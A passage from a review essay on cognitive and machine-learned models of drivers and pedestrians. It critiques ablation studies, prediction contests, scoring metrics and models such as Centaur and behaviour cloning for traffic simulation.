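| Uncertainty about the other car's path | Avoided every crash with the drifting and turning cars |
| Expecting others to follow the rules | Avoided nearly every crash with the turning car |
| Delay in moving the foot between pedals | Braked about 0.2 s sooner |
| Judging distance and speed from the size and growth of the image | Braked too soon when following at a distance |
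| Limit on how little looming the driver can detect | Braked too soon when following at a distance |
| Valuing plans that yield information | Almost none |

The aim here is to match human behaviour, including crashes, so a simulated driver that crashes less often than people do is a worse model. Most participants hit the car that drifted in at the medium angle, and the simulated driver hit it in 82% of runs. When the simulated driver could consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52%. Schumann and colleagues conclude that people crash partly because they cannot weigh many options in time and partly because they cannot tell where the other car will go.

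Some removals are more informative than others. The pedal delay was set to 0.2 seconds, so removing it was bound to save 0.2 seconds. Removing the value of information changed almost nothing, yet the paper describes the seven removals together as support for all the mechanisms. The researchers keep that mechanism because, in other simulations, it matters when something blocks the driver's view.

Removing accumulation does not show that the model needs this particular mechanism, because nothing is put in its place. In one simulated emergency, the driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice that the car ahead is braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot, or 1.4 seconds in total. Without accumulation the total is 0.8 seconds, which is too fast, but a fixed pause of 0.6 seconds would bring it back to 1.4. In a more urgent example, accumulation takes 0.4 seconds,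 so the same fixed pause would be wrong by only 0.2 seconds, which is small next to the differences between real drivers. None of the seven reduced models has a fixed pause. They also seem to have kept the settings tuned for the full model, since retuning would have hidden the effect of the pedal delay.

The model also steered at least half a second later than people did when the oncoming car drifted in at the shallow angle, and its response times varied less than theirs. Two likely reasons for the smaller variation are that every simulated driver has the same parameters and that this accumulator, unlike the standard one, adds no noise of its own. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, by Schumann, Engström and colleagues, has since extended the model to two road users who respond to each other.

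### Crossing as the best response to poor vision

A third group of models specifies fewer mental steps. The researcher sets the simulated pedestrian's goals and limits, and a reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best behaviour by trial and error. If the result resembles human behaviour, people may behave as they do because it suits their goals and limits.

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues modelled the decisions of 20 people who pressed a button in virtual reality when they felt safe to cross (*Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations*, 2023). A simulated pedestrian with perfect vision accepted every gap, even one of 2.3 seconds, because crossing was just possible at walking speed. With noise added to its vision, the simulated pedestrian, like people, accepted longer gaps more often and, for the same time-to-arrival, accepted gaps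 more often in front of faster cars. Earlier researchers had called this effect of speed a bias, but Wang and colleagues call it a rational adaptation to noisy vision.

The rational account of the speed effect is that pedestrians are less sure of a slow car's time-to-arrival, and so are more careful. This was true in the simulation, but noise in the eye cannot be the reason. At equal time-to-arrival a faster car is further away, where the same error in angle is a larger share of the distance, so noise in the eye should make the faster car harder to judge. The opposite result probably comes from the pedestrian's first guess at speed, which has the same spread for every car. In the experiment, that spread was about 3.5 metres per second, half of the slow car's speed but only a quarter of the fast car's. The rational account therefore seems to depend on an assumption about first impressions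 of speed, which researchers could check by asking people to estimate speeds.

*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger model that added cars that give way and a dislike of looming, and compared versions with and without each mechanism. The model reproduced four known effects in 280 trials, with at most two fitted parameters per person. Dislike of looming did not help by itself. In *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2026), simulated pedestrians with perfect vision accepted gaps at the same rates with or without this dislike.

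A behaviour is only optimal relative to a reward, and the researchers set the reward by hand. A safe crossing earns 20 points, a collision loses 20, and there is a small penalty for time. With these rewards alone, the simulated pedestrian should accept a risk of being hit of little more than 1% to save five seconds. But the learning algorithm also makes each reward 1% less valuable for every tenth of a second of delay. A safe crossing five seconds later is then worth only about 60% as much, and the acceptable risk rises to about 20%. People in a headset may take more risks than on a street, but hardly anyone would accept a one-in-five chance of being hit to save five seconds. Fitting a dislike of looming can make the simulated pedestrian more careful, but its behaviour is still rational only for someone with very odd preferences.

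In the terms used earlier, these models mostly explain why pedestrians cross as they do. The assumption of noisy vision is a claim about how they do it, but the trained network that turns estimates into decisions is not meant to describe mental steps. Wang and colleagues note that people may reach the same decisions by using simple visual cues.

Whether a model needs a particular mechanism also depends on its framework. Pedestrians in the reward-based models cross earlier when a car stops eight metres away instead of four, as people do, even though they have no separate accumulator and do not reason about the driver's intentions. The filter that combines their successive glimpses does some of what an accumulator would do.

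Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, trained a simulated driver and pedestrian together and compared their behaviour with recordings from a real crossing. The version with limits on both vision and movement matched the recordings best. They argue that the 2023 framework, of which Markkula was the lead author, is hard to extend to real traffic because it needs several theories to cover even two straight paths that cross.

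### Ten behaviours on a checklist

Lists of target behaviours have since grown. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, September 2026) evaluates a reward-trained pedestrian model on ten behaviours in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Six concern the decision to start crossing: hesitating, growing impatient, and responding to a car's time-to-arrival, its speed, its speed when giving way and its stopping distance. Two occur during the crossing, namely turning back and running. The last two are crossing several lanes in one go and crossing lane by lane.

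According to the paper's comparison, the new model reproduces all ten behaviours and no earlier model reproduces more than four. However, the last two behaviours are complementary, so an increase in one is automatically a decrease in the other. A behaviour usually counted as reproduced if the effect went in the right direction. Running should become more common in dense traffic, and the paper counts this as confirmed despite weak evidence (p < 0.1).

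In 10,000 crossings where the simulated cars did not give way to pedestrians, the model was also hit 7.5% of the time, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard pedestrian. The model's rate is still far above any plausible human rate, but avoiding collisions was not one of the ten behaviours.

The researchers left the removal of individual mechanisms to future work, so the model shows that its mechanisms together are enough to produce the ten patterns, but not which mechanisms matter. For example, the simulated pedestrian receives the elapsed time as an input, and each training episode ended after 60 seconds. It may therefore accept a gap that it refused earlier because its time is running out, whereas people at a kerb lose patience for other reasons. Training without the time limit would show whether the limit causes the simulated pedestrian's impatience.

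### What a failed simulation shows

If removing a mechanism from a simulation also removes a behaviour, then the behaviour depends on that mechanism, given everything else in the model, but this does not show that people have the mechanism. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that an entirely different theory might explain the same data as well or better. For example, people might judge the value of an action without predicting the future, or follow rules that link what they see directly to how they move. The researchers argue that such rules would also have to be very complex to cover the same behaviours, which is plausible, but they did not build a rival model of this kind.

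In their own results, either of two mechanisms could make simulated pedestrians hesitate. In some versions that looked only half a second ahead, pedestrians with perfect vision hesitated because they were uncertain what the driver would do. The researchers preferred noisy vision as the explanation because those versions failed to reproduce other behaviours. If a model contained both sources of hesitation, removing either one might change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of seven mechanisms would take 128 versions, and the seven removals from the collision model cover only eight of these, including the full model.

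The number of parameters also matters, because a model usually passes if any setting produces the behaviour. The 2023 study tried ten values for each free parameter, so versions with five parameters had 100,000 settings. Suppose that a behaviour appears by accident in one setting in 10,000. A version with two parameters has only 100 settings and will probably miss it, while a version with five will almost certainly show it. The larger model's extra mechanism then seems necessary, when the model only had more chances to produce the behaviour. Markkula and colleagues recognise this problem and treat success in a tiny region of settings as weak evidence. They also searched more finely where simpler models had failed. Their second experiment is a better safeguard, because extra settings chosen for other reasons don't help a model predict new encounters.

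The choice of behaviours can determine the result in advance. Markkula and colleagues chose five behaviours because earlier work had linked them to a wide range of mechanisms, and then concluded that explaining them takes a wide range of mechanisms. If they had instead chosen five effects of distance and speed on gap acceptance, noisy vision and a reward might have been enough. Their conclusion that human interaction on the road is complicated is probably right, but the behaviours they chose were unlikely to lead to a different one.

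A stricter test would use a list of behaviours drawn up by people who did not build the model. The list would include things that pedestrians and drivers almost never do, such as standing at the kerb in front of a stopped car or walking into traffic once in 13 crossings. The researchers would also replace a mechanism with a simple alternative, such as a fixed pause instead of evidence accumulation, and retune the model before comparing the two versions.

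## Prediction contests with statistical and machine-learned models

Prediction contests are a harder test than the one in the previous section, where researchers judged simulated road users by whether they behaved in recognisably human ways. In a contest, researchers give several models the same recorded situations and score their predictions of what each person did, ideally on cases that nobody used for fitting. Process models have a mixed record. For example, a regression predicted the braking data of Xue and colleagues better than the accumulator model did.

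A loss like that does not always count against a theory. The rival model may have had more information or more careful tuning, or the score may have rewarded something other than human-like behaviour. If none of these is true, the theory misses some regularity in what people do.

### A cognitive model against a regression and a neural network

In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) tested how well the 2023 model of interacting road users forecasts their behaviour. The model combines noisy vision, reasoning about the other person and evidence accumulation. They compared it with a logistic regression and Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts road users' paths from their recent movements.

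The task was to predict whether a driver without priority would go before a car that had priority. The data came from the first left-turn experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues, from drone recordings of German roundabouts, and from a simulator study of a crossroads. The cognitive model can only represent two straight paths that cross, so the researchers measured how far each vehicle had to travel to the point of conflict and treated every site as a right-angled junction. They also made the simulation about ten thousand times faster, because fitting the model would otherwise have taken too long.

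On each dataset, they split the cases at random into training and test sets ten times. An eleventh split put the least intuitive decisions, the smallest accepted gaps and the largest rejected ones, into the test set. They used three kinds of score:

- AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen accepted gap a higher probability than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.
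- Another score measures how many rejected gaps a model can identify without missing a single driver who pulled out.
- Average path error is the distance in metres between where the model placed the vehicle and where it actually was.

The cognitive model did best on path error. On the random splits of the roundabout data, its average error was 1.08 metres, compared with 1.33 for the regression and 1.43 for Trajectron++. The table shows how often the cognitive model was significantly better or worse than each other model across all the datasets.

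| Rival and type of score | Comparisons | Random splits: better / worse | Least intuitive cases: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, path error | 3 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Trajectron++, decisions | 8 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Regression, path error | 3 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Regression, decisions | 8 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 0 |

The path errors are hard to interpret because neither the cognitive model nor the regression can generate a path. The researchers trained two copies of Trajectron++ to do this, one on drivers who went and one on drivers who waited. If a model gave a 70% chance of going, about 70% of its paths came from the first copy. Trajectron++ therefore generated every path in the contest, and the cognitive model's error of 1.08 metres is the error of the cognitive model and Trajectron++ combined.

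The regression's score suggests that this division of labour alone reduced the network's error by 0.10 metres, and the cognitive model reduced it by another 0.25. Schumann and colleagues think the extra gain may come from timing. Their model also predicts when the driver will go, which lets the procedure discard paths with the wrong timing, whereas the regression predicted only the choice. A second regression for response times, like the one in the original left-turn study, could have supplied the timing, but nobody has tried this.

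### Was the contest fair?

The cognitive model can use only the current positions and speeds of two vehicles, so the researchers made the comparison fair by giving its rivals the same information, with two moments of recorded movement and no surrounding traffic. Trajectron++ can use much more. The contest therefore tests how well each model uses the same limited information. This is the right test for judging a theory, but not for choosing software for a car whose sensors cover the whole roundabout.

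The network had better input than the cognitive model because it received positions in two dimensions, not only distances along the route. To estimate the effect of this difference, the researchers gave a second regression the two-dimensional positions. On the random splits of the left-turn and roundabout data, it beat the first regression in three of eight comparisons and never did worse. Some of the network's lead on decisions may therefore come from its input.

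The selection procedure also favoured the cognitive model. Schumann and colleagues tried 16 versions of it, chose the best by their scores on the test sets, and then compared those versions with the other models on the same test sets. They used one version for path error and another for everything else. On one AUC measure for the left turns, the 16 versions scored between 0.936 and 0.970, and they picked the one that scored 0.970. The paper reports no such search for the other models, so the cognitive model's scores are probably a little too high.

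Both winning versions also left out part of the theory, since the car with priority kept its speed instead of responding to the other driver. Bontje and colleagues point out that the study did not test what accumulation itself contributes.

The result on the least intuitive cases is the most interesting for safety. Suppose the test set contains drivers who accepted gaps of three seconds and drivers who rejected gaps of seven. A model that relies on gap length alone ranks every pair wrongly and gets an AUC of 0, however well it describes ordinary drivers. A model needs other information to do better, such as how speed and distance affect the decision. The cognitive model beat the regression in six of eight comparisons of this kind, and Schumann and colleagues conclude that building in cognitive theory makes predictions more robust.

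The comparison with Trajectron++ weakens that conclusion. The network contains no theory of cognition, yet the cognitive model never beat it on these cases and did worse twice. The regression may have done badly because it is too rigid. The researchers also selected the cases by what the drivers did, so some of these drivers were probably distracted or misjudged the gap, which no model could infer from positions and speeds. The cases are rare responses to ordinary situations. Testing whether a model transfers to rare situations would require leaving, for example, all the fastest cars out of the training data.

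### A threshold model beats an accumulator

*Interacting with Yielding Vehicles* (Tian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that one process model outperformed another. Sixty people in a virtual-reality room decided when to cross between two cars. The second car started braking 38.5 metres from the participant and stopped 2.5 metres short. The 12 conditions combined three speeds with four gaps between the cars.

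In the model that Tian and colleagues propose, the pedestrian first makes a quick decision from how fast the image of the second car is growing. Pedestrians who decide to wait then look for signs that the car is yielding. The cue they use is the rate of change of tau, the inverse of the relative looming in the braking studies. Tau is roughly the time left before the car arrives at its present speed, so for a car at constant speed it falls by one second every second, a rate of −1. For a car at distance Z and speed v that brakes at a rate d, the rate is

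Zd / v² − 1

The car needs a distance of v² / 2d to stop. If that is no more than Z, then Zd / v² is at least one half, and the rate of change of tau is at least −0.5. A pedestrian who notices that the rate has passed −0.5 has therefore detected that the car is braking hard enough to stop in time. For a car 38.5 metres away at 11.2 metres per second that brakes at 1.73 m/s², the rate is −0.47, only just past that point. When Tian and colleagues fitted the switching point to the data, the best value was −0.44, and its closeness to the theoretical value is the best evidence for their model.

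They compared the model with an accumulation model from an earlier study and with a small neural network. They counted a condition as matched if a statistical test found no clear difference between the predicted and observed distributions of crossing times. The middle column gives the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative curves, averaged over the 12 conditions.

| | Conditions matched | Average largest gap | Typical error in mean crossing time |
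|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | 10 of 12 | 0.14 | about 0.3 s |
| Accumulation model | 2 of 12 | 0.26 | 0.49 s |
| Neural network | 2 of 12 | 0.21 | 0.69 s |

The accumulation model's typical mistake was to predict that pedestrians would cross while the car was still moving fast, when hardly any real pedestrians did. This error is useful to know about because it shows modellers where to look. But Tian and colleagues did not refit the accumulation model. They took its parameters from a paper that also had to account for cars signalling their intentions with external displays, whereas they estimated the threshold model's parameters from the same trials they scored it on. They tested no model on held-out data. The neural network had 3,169 parameters but did worse than a model with about ten, which suggests that it was poorly designed or trained. Its score therefore can't be used to estimate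 how well these pedestrians' behaviour could be predicted.

The winning model also includes part of accumulation theory. After each simulated decision, it uses a shifted Wald distribution to sample the delay before the pedestrian moves. A one-boundary accumulator with constant drift produces this same distribution of response times, though Tian and colleagues use it only as a convenient curve. Their result therefore counts against one accumulation model with borrowed parameters, but much less against the idea that people accumulate evidence.

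### What the score rewards

Scores can mislead even when the training is adequate. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study in which 58 drivers faced sudden emergencies. In one, a car cut in 20 metres ahead, and 54 drivers braked while four steered. The researchers fitted an accumulation model of the choice between braking and steering, and compared it with IDM and Gipps, two standard traffic models that can only brake, and with MOBIL, a standard model of lane changes. The table gives the percentage of drivers' decisions that each model matched.

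| Driver's initial speed | Accumulation model | Brake-only models | Lane-change model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.8 m/s | 95.4% | 100% | 79.6% |
| 29.4 m/s | 95.9% | 100% | 83.1% |
| 31.7 m/s | 84.7% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| 33.9 m/s | 87.5% | 90.5% | 86.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the accumulation model predicts drivers' decisions more accurately, but the brake-only models score higher than it does at every speed. These models always predict braking, so their score equals the share of drivers who braked.

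Percentage agreement is a poor score for behaviour that is partly random. Suppose that 90% of drivers brake and 10% steer, and that nothing measurable distinguishes the two groups. A model that brakes in a random 90% of runs and steers in the rest has the right probabilities, but agrees with the drivers only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always brakes agrees 90% of the time, although it gives steering a probability of zero. Scoring the models by the probability they gave to what each driver did would rank the first model higher.

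This is a better defence of accumulation models in general than of this one. If the researchers compared every simulated choice with every real one, the scores imply that the model steered in about 4% of runs at every speed. Real drivers never steered at the two lower speeds but did so about one time in ten at the two higher ones, a change the model did not reproduce.

Huang and colleagues also count it as a success that their model never crashed, while the competing models crashed in up to 2.7% of runs at the higher speeds. But two of the 58 real drivers crashed after the cut-in, so a faithful model should crash occasionally too. The accumulation model also had an advantage because its parameters were fitted to these drivers, whereas IDM and MOBIL used standard values.

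When models forecast movements over time, their ranking can depend on whether the score measures realistic behaviour or error from moment to moment. *A new car-following model with incorporation of Markkula's framework of sensorimotor control* (Durrani and Lee, 2024) presents a model in which evidence accumulates until the driver adjusts the pedals, then starts accumulating again. Existing car-following models respond continuously or after a fixed reaction time. Durrani and Lee tested their model on 50 drivers in a simulator and on recordings of real traffic, and found that it reproduced drivers' speed, acceleration and spacing more realistically than three established models. According to Bontje and colleagues, however, it had the lowest moment-to-moment error only when drivers were approaching a stopped vehicle.

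Both results can be true, because a realistic model scores badly when its timing is slightly wrong. Suppose a driver lifts off the accelerator and the car's acceleration drops at once by 1 m/s². One model predicts the same sudden drop, but a second late, so its total squared error is 1. A second model predicts a steady decline that starts a second before the real drop and ends a second after it. No driver behaves like that, but the model's total squared error is only one sixth.

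Schumann and colleagues found the same conflict within their own model. When they trained it to produce more varied predictions, it forecast decisions better and paths worse. A contest decided by average error will therefore tend to favour models that predict an average driver. An automated vehicle planning around a pedestrian needs to know the range of things that person might do, so a forecast that blurs them together is worse for that purpose.

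### How much there is to predict

A theory's accuracy should be judged against how predictable the decisions are. Suppose that drivers go 80% of the time at long gaps and 20% at short gaps, that both kinds of gap are equally common, and that nothing else predicts their choices. The best possible theory would then be right 80% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A theory that is right 74% of the time achieves 24 of the 30 possible percentage points of improvement over guessing, or 80%. The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) call this share the completeness of a theory.

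The highest achievable predictive accuracy is unknown in real data, but the accuracy of a flexible machine-learned model trained on enough data gives a lower limit for it. Researchers can then make the comparison Shmueli recommends, between a theory and the best available predictor. A wide gap shows that the theory misses something, but doesn't identify what.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices between about ten thousand pairs of gambles, far more than earlier studies had used. They then trained neural networks that each had to obey a particular theory. One network had to value each gamble by multiplying probabilities by the subjective worth of the payoffs, as expected utility theory requires, but could learn any curve for that worth. Another could also distort the probabilities,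 as in prospect theory. They then removed the restrictions step by step.

Each step showed how much one assumption reduced accuracy. The main lesson was that the value people place on a gamble depends on the alternative. The researchers then built a simpler theory with two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities, each weighted according to the pair of gambles on offer. It predicted nearly as well as an unrestricted network while remaining simple enough for a person to understand.

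By Jarecki and colleagues' definition, neither this theory nor prospect theory is a process model. Machine learning helped to find a better description of what people choose, but how they choose remained an open question.

A later analysis showed that a network also learns the peculiarities of its data. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Tobias Thomas and colleagues compared these choices, made online, with choices made in a laboratory. Even when one gamble was plainly better, the online participants' choices were closer to 50–50, probably because they paid less attention. Some of the patterns a network finds may therefore come from how researchers collected the data. A network trained on drivers in a simulator could similarly learn how people behave when they know they can't get hurt.

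### A language model that predicts choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) extended this approach from one kind of decision to a large part of experimental psychology. It introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's large language model Llama trained further on transcripts of 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than established cognitive models in nearly every experiment. People also tended to take longer over choices where Centaur spread its probability more evenly across the options.

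Centaur's critics do not dispute that it predicts well. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) call it a model without a theory, and report that it can repeat back 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to choose a particular option. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the transcripts than on understanding the task.

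Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) raised the most important objection for contests. Centaur predicts each choice after reading all the participant's real earlier choices, but when the team had it generate whole sessions on its own, its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

A model can predict a person's next choice well but simulate their behaviour badly. Suppose a participant repeats the previous choice 90% of the time and switches only when the other option starts to pay better. A rule that always predicts "same as last time" is right 90% of the time when given the participant's actual last choice. A process model that learns from the payoffs but sometimes mistimes the switch may well score lower. When each model instead runs on its own previous choices, the rule never switches, while the process model switches for the same reason as the participant.

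Binz and colleagues had run some simulations of this kind. In the two-step task, Centaur's simulated participants ranged from ones who seemed to act by habit to ones who seemed to plan, much as real participants do. But Feher da Silva and Hare showed that participants who misunderstand the task can look habitual. A model trained on their choices would reproduce this behaviour without showing that a misunderstanding caused it.

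Centaur is more convincing as a tool for improving theories. For one experiment, Binz and colleagues asked another language model to propose a simple strategy that people might be using. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy missed, and revised the strategy until it predicted about as well as Centaur. Comparing a theory with a good predictor works better than comparing it with raw data, because much of the error against raw data is noise. If 12 of 20 drivers accept a gap and the theory predicts 50%, the difference could easily be due to chance. A predictor trained on thousands of other decisions can indicate whether the true figure is nearer 50% or 60%.

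### Machine-learned road users

Companies that test automated vehicles in simulation face the problem that Namazova and colleagues identified, because the simulated drivers have to run on their own. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. In the simplest, behaviour cloning, a network learns from recordings to produce the action that a human driver took in each situation. In open-loop use the network plans a fixed path from one starting point, while in closed-loop use it receives a new situation at every step, which depends partly on its earlier actions.

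A low error in the first setting does not guarantee good driving in the second. In recordings made ten times a second, drivers nearly always do what they did a tenth of a second before. A network that learns to continue the current action will therefore predict very accurately, but a car driven by it would brake too late or not at all. Rahmani and colleagues observe that earlier surveys neglect two related requirements: simulations must stay stable over long periods, and their forecasts must remain valid when someone intervenes. The models in the earlier rush-hour example failed the second requirement.

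A model can also have a good average score and still predict behaviour in emergencies poorly. Suppose a test set has 10,000 encounters, ten of which are emergencies. One model is wrong by 1 metre on average in both ordinary encounters and emergencies. Another is wrong by 0.98 metres in ordinary encounters and by 5 metres in emergencies. The second model has the lower average error, at 0.984 metres, but its error in emergencies is five times as large. A larger network and more ordinary driving data would improve the average but might not reduce the error in emergencies.

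Hybrid models try to combine the flexibility of machine learning with constraints from psychology, but they use psychological theory in different parts of the model. In the contest by Schumann and colleagues, the cognitive model predicted the decision and its timing, and a neural network generated the path. Waymo's surprise model does roughly the reverse, with a learned network providing the input to an accumulator.

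A third approach gives a learned decision-maker human limits. Wang and colleagues used it in a 2024 crossing model and in a 2026 pedestrian model that they tested on ten behaviours. The simulated pedestrian in the 2026 model judges distances with noisy vision, reconsiders only every 0.3 seconds, and starts to move after an average delay of 0.35 seconds. These values come from experiments on vision and movement, so the learning algorithm can't adjust them to fit the traffic data. Wang and colleagues report that the trained pedestrian also worked on new maps, and that a little further training adapted it to places where drivers yield more often. They contrast it with deep-learning predictors, which can lose accuracy when moved to another location.

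In a 2026 thesis, Wang used a human-like pedestrian to test an automated vehicle's complete control system, with each responding to the other. The test result depends partly on how realistically the pedestrian behaves. If it hesitates less than people do, the vehicle may pass a test that it should fail.

So far, researchers have mostly compared these hybrid pedestrian models with other models by the behaviours they reproduce. A fairly inexpensive experiment could answer the remaining question of whether the built-in limits improve forecasts of real people's behaviour. Researchers would train the hybrid and an unrestricted network on the same recordings of ordinary crossings, first a few hundred and then many thousands, and test both on situations absent from the recordings, such as a car that brakes late. If the limits describe people correctly, the hybrid should need fewer recordings and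 lose less accuracy in the new situations. If the unrestricted network catches up only after many thousands of recordings, the limits would still be useful for predicting behaviour in emergencies, because nobody has that many recordings of emergencies.
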